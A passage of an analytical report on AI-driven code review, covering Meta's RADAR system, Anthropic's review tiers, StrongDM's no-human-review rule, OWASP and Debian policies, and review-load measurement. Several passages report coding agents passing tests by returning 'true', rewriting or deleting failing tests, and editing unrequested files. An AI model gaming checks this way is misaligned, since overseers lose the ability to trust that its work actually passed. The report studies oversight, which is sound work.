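|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same edit in many files | The script | None | No |
| A bulk-editing tool that uses a language model | The tool's configuration | Usually P20 | Yes |
| RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance | Its record on that kind of task | P20, or P50 for trusted tasks | Yes |
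| A person | Their role and experience | P5 by default | Yes |

Fixed scripts skip the later checks because people have already reviewed the script, which does the same thing every time. RACER works from *runbooks*, prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, each runbook must have caused no incidents, produced few changes that people undid or rejected, and had enough changes merged to judge it by. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes stop any one runbook from flooding the system. Meta also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised.

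A person usually qualifies through their job or by having made more than ten changes in the past year. They also need an associated on-call rotation, a schedule of engineers who respond when the software breaks. RADAR excludes drafts, changes someone has already rejected, and changes that contain blocklisted phrases or touch blocklisted files. No matter who made it, a change can't involve open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

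The *Diff Risk Score* comes next. It is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to do harm, mainly by causing a production incident (a failure in the live service). The thresholds are percentiles: P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest half. People therefore face a stricter default than agents do. The difference is understandable, because a trusted runbook repeats one narrow job, while a person could be changing anything. Each part of Meta can set its own thresholds, and one organisation effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

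The AI reviewer checks the code for safe and risky signals. Safe signals include removing unused code, reorganising code without changing what it does, formatting, comments, logging and new tests. Risky signals include bugs, security holes, slow code, large structural changes, and a complexity rating of four or more. RADAR accepts a change only if every part of it falls into a safe category and the AI reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risky signal sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the AI reviewer is right when its confidence is 8, so that score doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the change is safe.

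The last stage is "deterministic validation", meaning automated checks that give the same answer every time. Adams and colleagues describe little of it beyond a requirement that test and build results be acceptable. Automated changes then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. Some human-written changes can merge at once, but a person must review them afterwards. Those that meet stricter criteria need no human review. Authors can always choose to wait for a colleague's review instead.

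### Two changes go through the checks

Suppose the online shop used RADAR with Meta's default rules. (The scores here are invented.) A runbook for removing unused code finds a function that formats fax numbers and hasn't been called for years, and an agent deletes it. An engineer submits the postcode fix on the same day.

| Check | Deleting the fax function | The postcode fix |
|---|---|---|
| Source | RACER, with a trusted runbook | An engineer |
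| Eligibility | Clean 60-day record, under the daily cap | Suitable role, on-call rotation, no blocklisted files |
| Risk score | 12th percentile, under the P50 limit | 30th percentile, over the P5 limit |
| AI reviewer | Only removes unused code, confidence 9 | Can't overrule the score |
| Tests | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Merges after the waiting period | Goes to a colleague |

The colleague then gets a chance to remember the delivery prices. If a trusted runbook had produced the postcode fix, the same score would have been well under its P50 limit, and catching the problem would have depended on whether the AI reviewer looked beyond the changed lines.

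### What the results can and can't show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached more than 25,000 reviews a day. It approved 60.31% of the changes that its rules let it consider, which doesn't mean that 60% of Meta's code merges unread. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes.

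These impressive ratios are weak evidence that RADAR reviews code well, because RADAR is supposed to take only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, and the comparison group contains the changes it was designed to avoid.

The risk score alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes would cause 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 would cause 40, a rate of about 0.44%. The flagged changes would be over 13 times as likely to cause an incident, before any person or AI had reviewed the code. An AI reviewer that approved every unflagged change without checking it would therefore appear to have an excellent record. RADAR's other filters, such as the requirement for a runbook to have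 caused no incidents in 60 days, should widen the gap further.

A smaller problem is that the paper calculates the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR didn't merge. If some of those were never merged, they could not have caused incidents, and counting them lowers the calculated rate. This could reduce the rate by a factor of 1.6 at most, so it can't explain most of the difference.

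Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Experts examined every incident by hand, and they report in a footnote that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which apparently means that a person would not have caught them either. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts were judging in hindsight, and the number of incidents is not stated. A much better test would send a random half of the eligible changes to people and compare the outcomes.

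The low rates are still useful to a company deciding whether to use such a system. They suggest that the whole funnel, including the filters, can pick out a large number of changes that seldom cause incidents. They don't show whether the AI reviewer added anything to the filters, or whether human review would have made the same changes even safer.

There is less evidence on loosening the threshold. Meta raised it from P25 to P50, and the paper says this increased the share of changes RADAR approved without making the code less safe. But the paper gives the approval rate only for the period after the change, and its safety figures cover all 535,000 reviews, so readers can't compare the two periods.

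The abstract reports an impossible reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, since no duration can fall by more than 100%. The results table repeats the figure without giving the medians. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer. If RADAR's median was 10 hours, the human-reviewed median would then be 43, and the real reduction would be about 77%. If Meta meant 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%. The reported 35% cut in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review is mathematically possible. Both figures compare RADAR's easy changes with harder ones, and Adams and colleagues don't publish the statistical model they used to adjust for other differences.

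### Tiers and samples at Anthropic

Anthropic also ties human review to risk, but its published account sorts risk first by codebase rather than by individual change. Clinton wrote in August 2026 that some entire codebases require strict human approval, and that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Elsewhere, AI reviewers can approve changes. Clinton doesn't say which codebases are in which tier, or how much code merges without a person reading it.

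Anthropic has since built this approach into its Claude Approvals agent. According to the agent's documentation page, *Claude Approvals*, a team's written policy can set different rules for different parts of a repository. If several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies.

Tiers based on location are easier for engineers to understand than a risk score, because everyone can know that a person reads all changes to the payment code. But such tiers are also cruder. A person would have to review even the deletion of an unused function from the payment code, and a dangerous change could merge unread if it was in code that nobody had thought to protect, which might include the code for the postcode box.

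Anthropic has two further safeguards. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", in which their comments go to people for approval until the company trusts the reviewer, and staff test them by trying to slip malicious changes through. Anthropic also logs each automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones.

When people check a larger share of the riskier changes, a team has to weight the results by tier to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose AI reviewers approve 1,000 changes in a week, 900 low risk and 100 medium risk. (Clinton gives no such figures.) People check 9 of the low-risk approvals and find no mistakes, and check 20 of the medium-risk ones and find 2. That suggests about 10 bad approvals among the medium-risk changes and none among the rest, or 1% overall. The unweighted rate, 2 errors in 29 checks, is 7% because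 the sample overrepresents medium-risk changes. Finding no errors in nine checks is also weak evidence that the low-risk approvals were sound. If one in ten was wrong, nine checks would still find no errors 39% of the time. A team therefore needs many weeks of samples to conclude much about the low-risk tier.

In a newer account, from October 2026, Wang describes the Claude Code team's aim of minimising human review time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (November 2026) summarises the team's process as layers of automated verification and AI review, with human approval for changes risky enough to need it. So the tiers remain, but the team now treats human reading mainly as something to reduce.

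Under the team's principle, "You land it, you own it", whoever merges a change is answerable for it. Responsibility is clear when an engineer does the merging, but less so in a company where, according to Clinton, an internal version of an agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code and engineers own the final approval. An engineer can own an approval without having read the change. Wang also acknowledges that the process isn't finished and, InfoQ reports, describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight and a control that the team does not yet have.

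### Rules that forbid human review, and rules that require it

Some organisations reject tiers. StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, set up an AI team in July 2025 with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and another that forbids people to write the code. The programmer Willison (2026) places the team at what Dan Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, named after factories where robots can work with the lights off.

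McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents working alone used to accumulate errors until the program collapsed, but from late 2024 they began to build on correct work during long runs. Ordinary tests were still not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to suit the code.

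StrongDM therefore judges software by what it does for a user. The team writes *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that agents can't tailor the code to them. A language model assesses the results, and the team measures *satisfaction*, the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs.

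Scenario testing is a better substitute for review than it may sound. The author's test for the postcode fix checked only that the page accepted a lower-case postcode. A scenario in which a customer enters one and then pays for an order would have exposed the missing delivery price without relying on a colleague's memory.

But scenarios can miss faults in situations they don't include, and the imitations can be wrong in the same way as the code, as with the imitation courier that replied in pounds. An average can also hide failures that affect one group of users, since the 30 unsatisfying runs might include every customer without a postcode. McCarthy publishes no figures on faults or incidents, so the argument rests on the method and the team's own experience.

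OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, sets the opposite rule. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells teams not to deploy AI-generated code that no human has reviewed and approved. Every such change needs a human owner, and approval should mean that a developer, not an AI, has "reviewed and understood the change". OWASP's two main reasons are that an AI tool can't accept responsibility for what it writes, and that an agent's tests of its own code provide no independent assurance, since agents sometimes delete or weaken failing tests.

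Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux operating system, voted for a milder position in August 2026. Its *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Under it, Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before submitting it, and holds them to the same standards whatever tools they use. Debian's official count, *vote 002 results* (2026), shows that 425 people voted and that this text beat all the other options. The closest contest, 203 to 148, was against a proposal that also expected contributors to understand their changes fully but asked them to disclose substantial use of AI. A proposal to ban AI-assisted contributions failed.

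Debian's resolution asks contributors to review their own AI-assisted work but doesn't require anyone else to read it. OWASP doesn't clearly require a second person either, so a change could satisfy both sets of guidance with only one person understanding it. Newman and colleagues describe both organizations as requiring human review of all pull requests, which overstates Debian's resolution.

The strongest reason to require a human reader is that after a failure, somebody has to explain the fault, repair it, and answer to the people it harmed, which is hard to do for code nobody has read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulations are not ready for it.

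A defender of StrongDM could reply that requiring review doesn't make anyone read the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". A team that requires review may believe that somebody understands each change when nobody does, while a team that forbids human review at least knows it has to find faults another way.

OWASP recognises part of this problem, warning that agents often edit files they had no need to touch and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss those edits. It recommends making close reading easier by limiting which files an agent can reach and having tools flag unexpected edits. If people still can't keep up, the rule implies that the team should merge less code, which is a coherent position but a major sacrifice.

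Meta and Anthropic break both rules, since they merge some AI-written code unread and have people read the rest. On safety alone, I think RADAR's record is evidence against requiring a person to read every trivial change, although it can't settle the question for security, where one rare fault may do great harm. The record lends little support to StrongDM's approach, because RADAR sends risky changes to people.

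### What safe changes do to a team's knowledge

If a team merges 200 changes a week and nobody reads 60% of them, about 6,000 changes a year add nothing to anyone's knowledge of the code, however safe each one is. A risk score estimates the chance of an incident, not how much a change alters what engineers need to know.

Unread changes can make a team's existing knowledge out of date, as well as failing to add to it. Suppose a refactoring moves the postcode conversion from the checkout page to a shared address module. The shop behaves as before, so RADAR's AI reviewer could reasonably count the change as safe, but the colleague who knew where the conversion happened would now be wrong about it.

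The effect probably varies a lot among the kinds of change that RADAR treats as safe.

| Safe change | Likely effect if nobody reads it |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Almost none |
| Removing unused code | Leaves the team with less code to understand |
| Reorganising code without altering its behaviour | Engineers' memory of where things are goes out of date |
| Adding tests | Nobody knows what the tests check |
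| Adding checks for unexpected inputs | Engineers may not know how the program now handles a failure |

Deleting the fax function may even reduce comprehension debt, since nobody has to understand code that no longer exists. A team that wanted to keep understanding its code could let agents delete and reformat code without review, but have someone read any change that reorganises an important module. Its tiers would then depend on both the harm a fault could do and how much the change would surprise the people who maintain the code.

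If the team doesn't do this, reviews in the top tier may get worse too. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said that reviewers who know the files give deeper feedback. A tier system relies on such reviewers for its riskiest changes, but after a year of refactoring that nobody read, they may no longer recognise files they used to know.

Tiers can also help people understand the code that matters most, by giving them more time to review it. Say the team has 40 hours a week for review. If the 120 safe changes take four minutes each, they use up eight hours, which leaves 24 minutes for each of the other 80. Merging the safe changes unread raises that to 30 minutes. The gain is smaller than the number of safe changes suggests, because they tend to be the quickest to read, and it disappears if managers use the eight hours for something else.

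Adams and colleagues raise this trade-off. They write that a "network analysis" shows it is favourable at Meta for now, because RADAR handles different changes from those people usually review, and that the balance may shift as automation expands. The paper doesn't include the analysis, so readers can't judge the claim. Developers elsewhere still seem to learn from review. When Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference too small to be conclusive. One interviewee was reluctant to hand reviews to an agent because reviewing was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

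Sampling could make up for some of the loss, but not in the form Anthropic describes. If people check a tenth of the 120 unread changes, 108 remain unread. Weighting the sample by risk also directs people to the approvals most likely to be wrong, which may all be in a few parts of the code. A team that wants to stay familiar with its code would do better to weight the sample towards code that nobody has read recently, and to give each change to someone who may have to repair that code. A security specialist from outside the team may catch a bad approval, but the team won't learn the code from that check.

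In principle, people still read more of the changes under Meta's option of merging first and reviewing later. Reviewers have less pressure to rush because they aren't holding anyone up, but they also have less reason to review a change at all once it is live and working. Adams and colleagues don't report how many of these later reviews take place or how thorough they are.

Summaries take much less time. A weekly note could group the 120 changes and leave out the formatting, so that the team reads one line about the postcode conversion moving to the address module. That would correct the colleague's outdated knowledge in a few seconds. The note would work best for facts about where things are and what they are for, and would do little to teach engineers how the code works in the detail they need to repair it. It would also have to stay short, given Bakker's complaint about agent-written descriptions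 that take too long to read. If an agent failed to detect that its refactoring had changed something, the note would omit the most important line.

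## How is review load measured, and does AI review reduce it?

Companies that merge changes unread do so largely because code arrives faster than people can read it. At Meta, the number of significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that increase to coding agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending.

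Review load is the amount of work that reaches reviewers relative to the time they have for it. Few teams measure it directly. Most count things that are easier to record, and their choice of measure matters because one measure can rise while another falls.

### One change, eight measures

Suppose the engineer submits the postcode fix for review at 10:00 on a Monday, and an AI reviewer comments two minutes later. A colleague opens the change at 15:00, reads for 12 minutes and posts the comment about delivery prices. The engineer uploads a revision at 11:00 on Tuesday. The colleague opens it at 14:00, reads for five minutes and approves it, and the engineer merges it at 14:10.

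| Measure | The postcode fix | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | Adds one | How long or difficult each one is |
| Lines per pull request | About 12 | How much other code the reviewer has to know |
| Hours spent reviewing | The colleague's estimate, perhaps half an hour | Reviews that nobody got round to |
| Active reading time | 17 minutes | Whether the reader was paying attention |
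| Time to first response | 5 hours 12 minutes, or 2 minutes if the AI counts | Everything after the first comment |
| Time to merge | 28 hours 10 minutes | Who was holding the change up |
| Rounds of review | Two | Whether the code was poor or the reviewer careful |
| Open reviews per person | One, until Tuesday afternoon | How much work each one involves |

Reading took about 1% of the time between opening the change and merging it. The change waited nearly 20 hours for its author, mostly overnight. A long time to merge therefore doesn't show that reviewers have too much to read.

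In 2022 Meta described *time in review*, which counts only the periods when a change is waiting for its reviewers (about eight hours at Meta). Meta paired it with "eyeball time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. If reviews got faster because people had started approving without reading, eyeball time would fall, so the two figures should be read together.

Hours spent reviewing have a different weakness, which is that they can't exceed the time a team has for review. A team with 40 hours a week for review will report about 40, whether its queue holds 45 hours of work or 450. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues reported 6 to 10 hours of reviewing a week, but that figure doesn't measure how much time they needed.

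Estimating review hours from lines of code requires a reading speed. The usual advice comes from a study of a Cisco team, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells review tools. SmartBear recommended reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour. Those figures are based on code that people wrote by hand two decades ago, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing an agent's code.

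The number of pull requests per reviewer depends on which pull requests are counted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the load per reviewer about doubled at a company that had told its engineers to double their output. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing had risen to only 1.5 times. But that ratio appears to include pull requests that no person reviewed. The share with any human review fell by about a quarter, so the number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose to only about 1.6 times its earlier level. The doubling is closer to the demand for review, and the 1.6 figure is closer to the work people did. Neither accounts for the growth of the median pull request from 35 lines to 61.

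A few prolific people can also dominate an average. In the open-source projects studied for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to get a formal review from someone other than the author. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The study separately tracks "fleet operators", apparently the 42 contributors who had 300 or more pull requests merged in a quarter, about five per working day. Their review rate fell below 30%. A team with one such person may have a review problem with that person's work, even if everyone else's is reviewed well.

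### More code without much more software

Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, but the amount of code is not a reliable measure of how much they accomplish. An agent can write the same function in 20 lines or 60, and the most useful change of the week may replace 200 lines with 50. At the company with the output target, lines per pull request rose while files per pull request did not, which the researchers say may reflect wordier AI-written code.

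Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from code to finished software. They estimate that AI tools had raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of edits) by 180% by the time developers had autonomous coding agents. The gains shrank sharply at each later stage. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports that a 741% increase in code written became a 20% increase in releases. Releases vary in size, so they are an imperfect measure of output, but Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use across four major app marketplaces.

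They attribute this to human bottlenecks, because AI speeds up some steps while the rest still wait for people. Demirer and colleagues put the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort at 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard economic formula, if the two kinds of effort have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying AI effort by ten raises output by 26%, and unlimited AI effort would add almost nothing beyond that.

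So the number of lines is a poor measure of what a team has gained, but a better measure of how much its reviewers have to read, because a reviewer has to read 60 unnecessary lines to find out that they are unnecessary.

### What Meta's growth would do to a small team

Take a team of five people who each have eight hours a week for review, or 40 hours in total. Their pull requests currently need 30 hours of reading, so they are coping. If the team's changes grow as Meta's did, and reading time grows in proportion to length, a year later the weekly work is

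30 × 1.51 × 2.059 ≈ 93 hours.

The assumption about length may not hold, since some of the extra lines may be repetitive and quick to read. If doubling the length of a change increases reading time by only 50%, review takes about 69 hours. Even if length has no effect on reading time, the larger number of changes takes 45 hours to review, which is still over the team's limit.

The next table shows the 93-hour case, in which the work grows by the same percentage each week and the team reads everything properly and in order.

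| Weeks from the start | Work arriving per week | Backlog | Wait for a new change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 40 hours | None | None |
| 26 | 53 hours | About 80 hours | 2 weeks |
| 39 | 70 hours | About 350 hours | 9 weeks |
| 52 | 93 hours | About 890 hours | 22 weeks |

Nothing seems wrong for the first three months because the team is using up its ten spare hours. After that, the backlog grows faster every week.

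No team would let a change wait 22 weeks. The five people could instead increase their review time from eight hours a week each to nearly 19. They could read less closely, giving each line 43% of the time it used to get, so someone who read 400 lines an hour would have to read about 930. Or they could review fewer changes, which would leave 57% of the code unread if they kept their old hours and reading speed.

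Developers seem to prefer reading code less closely over spending more time on review. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how they rationed their attention, 57% said they were selective about what they looked at within a pull request, 34% had set aside more time for review, and about 30% had narrowed the part of the codebase they review.

The company with the output target did all three. It had 50% more reviewers than before, but the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and nearly a third got no human review. Because the total number of pull requests had more than tripled, people still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before.

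### Where the work now waits

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), has the broadest evidence on where the extra code is delayed. It uses records from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to monitor their engineering work, including GitHub activity, tickets from the task tracker Jira and calendar events. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an update from 14 November that covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, between January 2021 and August 2026.

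Firms adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times, and the economists use those differences to estimate the tools' effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviews take an average of 20 hours at every firm. After some firms adopt agents, their average rises to 30 hours, while the average at the other firms rises to 24. Four hours of the increase happened at all firms, so the estimated effect of the agents is the remaining six hours.

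Chen and Stratton found that AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but these gains did not fully carry through to firms' software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

The last finding means agents can add to the review load both by producing more changes and by making a larger share of them need a second reading. For example, a team that gets 100 changes a week, 30% of which need a second reading after revision, has 130 readings to do. If agents doubled the number of changes and 45% needed a second reading, the team would have 290 readings to do, or 2.2 times as many. Buying more AI writing capacity would increase the load further unless the changes also improved.

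The main uncertainty is that firms chose when to adopt agents. A firm might do so as it starts an ambitious project whose changes would have been harder to review anyway, but this coincidence would have to occur at a great many firms to produce the whole effect. The data also come from firms that pay for a monitoring platform, and these firms may be more likely than others to manage their engineers by metrics.

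The results in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* only partly agree. It compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. This result may be specific to the company studied. The comparison is also narrower, because if agents fill everybody's review queue, reviews of hand-written code slow down too, and a comparison within the company misses that part of the effect.

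Overall waiting times can fall while human review remains slow, as happened at the company. During 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of its pull requests, then fell in early 2026. But among pull requests on which a person had commented, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more changes skipped human review.

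### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

Newman and colleagues tested whether people who use AI for review have less trouble keeping up with reviews. Respondents who said keeping up had been difficult outnumbered those who disagreed by 3.4 to one. Among people who had reviewed code before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

The researchers compared these answers with four measures of AI use: whether respondents had ever used AI for review, how often they used it, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on pull requests they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four was associated with less difficulty, either at present or compared with the past. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty at present (a correlation of 0.16). Those who saw AI comments more often also reported slightly more,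 though chance could explain that result.

Yet 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, while 11% said it had made it slower. Both findings can be true. If AI cut reading time by 30%, the example team's 93 hours would fall to 65, so each review would be quicker but the team would still be falling behind. AI would have to cut reading time by 57% to bring the work back to 40 hours.

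The time savings may also be smaller than people think. When Tufano and colleagues timed developers in the 2024 experiment, starting from an AI's review saved no time, although the AI was much weaker than current ones. Reading and checking AI comments also takes time. In the newer survey, 53% of respondents said AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, and 28% said they were difficult or slow to verify that often.

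People who are struggling with their review load have the most reason to try AI review, so finding that its users struggle more wouldn't show that it doesn't help. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees built a review agent after realising that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews".

This could hide a real benefit. Suppose overloaded reviewers rate their difficulty at 8 out of 10, then start using AI and lower their rating to 6, while less busy reviewers rate theirs at 4 and don't use AI. A survey would then find more difficulty among AI users, although AI had made their work easier. Asking people how things have changed since AI arrived doesn't solve the problem, because the busiest reviewers may also have had the largest increase in pull requests.

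The error could also run in the opposite direction. Teams that use AI for review probably also use it to write code, and a manager who has bought an AI reviewer may expect people to get through more changes. There were few non-users to compare against, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of it. Respondents who used it did so in different ways, which could have opposite effects on load: 79% used AI to understand a pull request, and 23% had it post comments automatically without editing them.

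A proper test would give an AI reviewer to a random half of a company's teams, then compare teams with and without it on their review backlogs, the hours they spent reviewing and how closely they read the code. Hours alone would not be enough, because a team that stopped reading carefully would appear to have saved the most time. The number of reviews would not be enough either. Open-source maintainers reviewed more pull requests after adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer, so any time it saved may have gone into more reviewing.

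So far, AI review most clearly reduces people's load when it replaces their reviews, as when Meta's RADAR merges changes without a human reading them. The claim that it also helps people keep up with the reviews they still do is based mostly on reviewers' own reports of their speed, and the survey's test did not support it.

### Work that moves from the author to the reviewer

How long a review takes depends partly on what the author did beforehand. An author who understands a change can explain it in two minutes, while a reviewer who has to reconstruct the reason for it from the code may need half an hour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, uses the term *reviewability debt* for the extra work a reviewer takes on when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear.

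Most respondents (77.8%) said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about author and reviewer effort, 43% described authors leaving work for the reviewer. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

The survey also asked how willing people would be to accept a change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. For a refactoring meant to preserve the program's behaviour, 52.3% were willing if a person had written it and 19.7% if an AI had. This was the largest drop among eight kinds of change. It probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI code always came second and referred specifically to *human* explanation. Refactoring is also one of the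 kinds of change that RADAR's AI reviewer treats as safe. Reviewers at a company without such a system may therefore spend a lot of time on the kind of change that Meta is willing to merge without a person reading it.

Respondents protected their time by postponing or skipping some AI-written pull requests. Almost 65% were more likely to do so when the description was vague and generic, and 51% when the pull request was very large and the author had not broken it into parts. This gives authors a reason to prepare their changes better. Until they do, these pull requests stay in the queue and lengthen the time to first response.

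Asked what they had started or stopped doing in review, 125 of the 200 survey respondents who gave substantive answers described more thorough checking, such as running the code themselves. Only 18 mentioned using AI to review or sort changes before a person read them. More may do so without having mentioned it, since the question was open-ended. But the answers suggest that AI-written code often increases the review work per change as well as the number of changes.

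The respondents are not typical of all developers. The researchers sought out people with relevant experience, many of them from open-source projects, where strangers can submit code and then disappear. At a company, a reviewer can usually ask the author about the code in person.

Reviewability debt can turn into comprehension debt when a reviewer is too busy to work out what an unexplained change does and why, and approves it anyway. The queue gets shorter, but the team is left with code that neither the author nor the reviewer can explain. A reviewer who does work this out spends more effort on the review, but somebody then understands the code.

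### How bots and targets distort the figures

The company with the output target had to separate human accounts from automated ones before it could measure review load. Automated accounts produced about 38% of its review records and about half of its comments. AI reviewers often respond within seconds, so counting their responses as first responses would have cut the measured wait for a reviewer to almost nothing, however long human reviewers took.

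Comment counts are just as misleading. If people leave ten comments on a batch of pull requests, and a year later they leave eight on a similar batch while an AI reviewer leaves another eight, the total has risen by 60%. That looks like closer scrutiny, but people are commenting 20% less. Anthropic's figure for pull requests with substantive comments has the same weakness.

Removing the bots only partly solves the problem. The researchers identified them through account names, email addresses and repetitive text, and checked doubtful cases by hand. Those methods work less well when an AI comments through a person's account. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 13% of those asked about their AI use said they posted AI-generated comments by hand without changing them, in addition to the 23% who had AI post them automatically. A count of "human" comments can therefore include many written by AI,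 some of which nobody read before they were posted.

Targets distort behaviour as well as figures. One interviewee in the same study mentioned needing "to merge 3 PRs a week" for performance reviews. An engineer with such a target could split the postcode fix into three pull requests, for the conversion, its test and the delivery prices. The fix would then need three reviews instead of one, and none of the three reviewers would see the whole change. The target also gives no credit for reviewing, so an engineer who spends an hour reading a colleague's change helps the colleague meet the target but loses time for their own work.

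The company that set out to double its merged pull requests shows little sign of this kind of gaming. Splitting work would have made pull requests smaller, but the median nearly doubled in size, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The increase in merged pull requests began when each engineer started using AI, rather than when the company announced the target, and routine maintenance did not account for it. The researchers could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

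The target did harm because it covered only the number of merged pull requests, which rose, and not the share that people commented on, which halved. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends also setting targets for review coverage and depth. These would have exposed the drop in comments, but reviewers could meet a coverage target by approving everything and a comment target by asking an AI to write the comments. Reading time is harder to fake, though a reviewer can leave a pull request open without reading it.

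## How can a team's understanding of its code be measured?

Reading time shows, at best, that someone had a chance to understand a change. To find out whether they understood it, a team can test what people know, watch them work on the code, or ask them. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), researchers usually have programmers describe a program, give opinions about it, rate their confidence, or edit and repair it. A company also has records of who wrote and reviewed each file.

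| Measure | What it captures | Cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of knowledge | What someone can recall, explain or predict about particular code | Writing the questions, then perhaps 20 minutes per person | Asking an AI for the answers |
| Performance | Whether someone can repair the code or change it safely | An hour or more per exercise | Choosing easy faults, or letting an agent do the work |
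| Records of exposure | Who has had a chance to learn which files | Very little, once a script collects them | Approving changes without reading them |
| Self-report | How well people think they understand the code | A minute or two | Giving the answer a manager wants |

### Anthropic's experiment with 52 developers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised study from Anthropic, is the best-known test of knowledge. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a warm-up, the developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio: a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o, a chat assistant that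 had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

Everyone then took a quiz without using AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven concepts from the tasks. Participants had to find errors, say what a piece of code did, and explain the ideas behind the library. They didn't have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want syntax errors to affect the scores.

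| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |

The difference in time could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but the difference in scores probably isn't (p = 0.01).

The 17% gap reported in both the paper and Anthropic's summary is in percentage points, since the summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%. In relative terms, the AI group scored about 25% lower. The 17-percentage-point figure may be slightly too high. The January version of the paper gives a difference of 4.15 out of 27 quiz points, or 15.4 percentage points, and its chart shows averages of about 50% and 65%.

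Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
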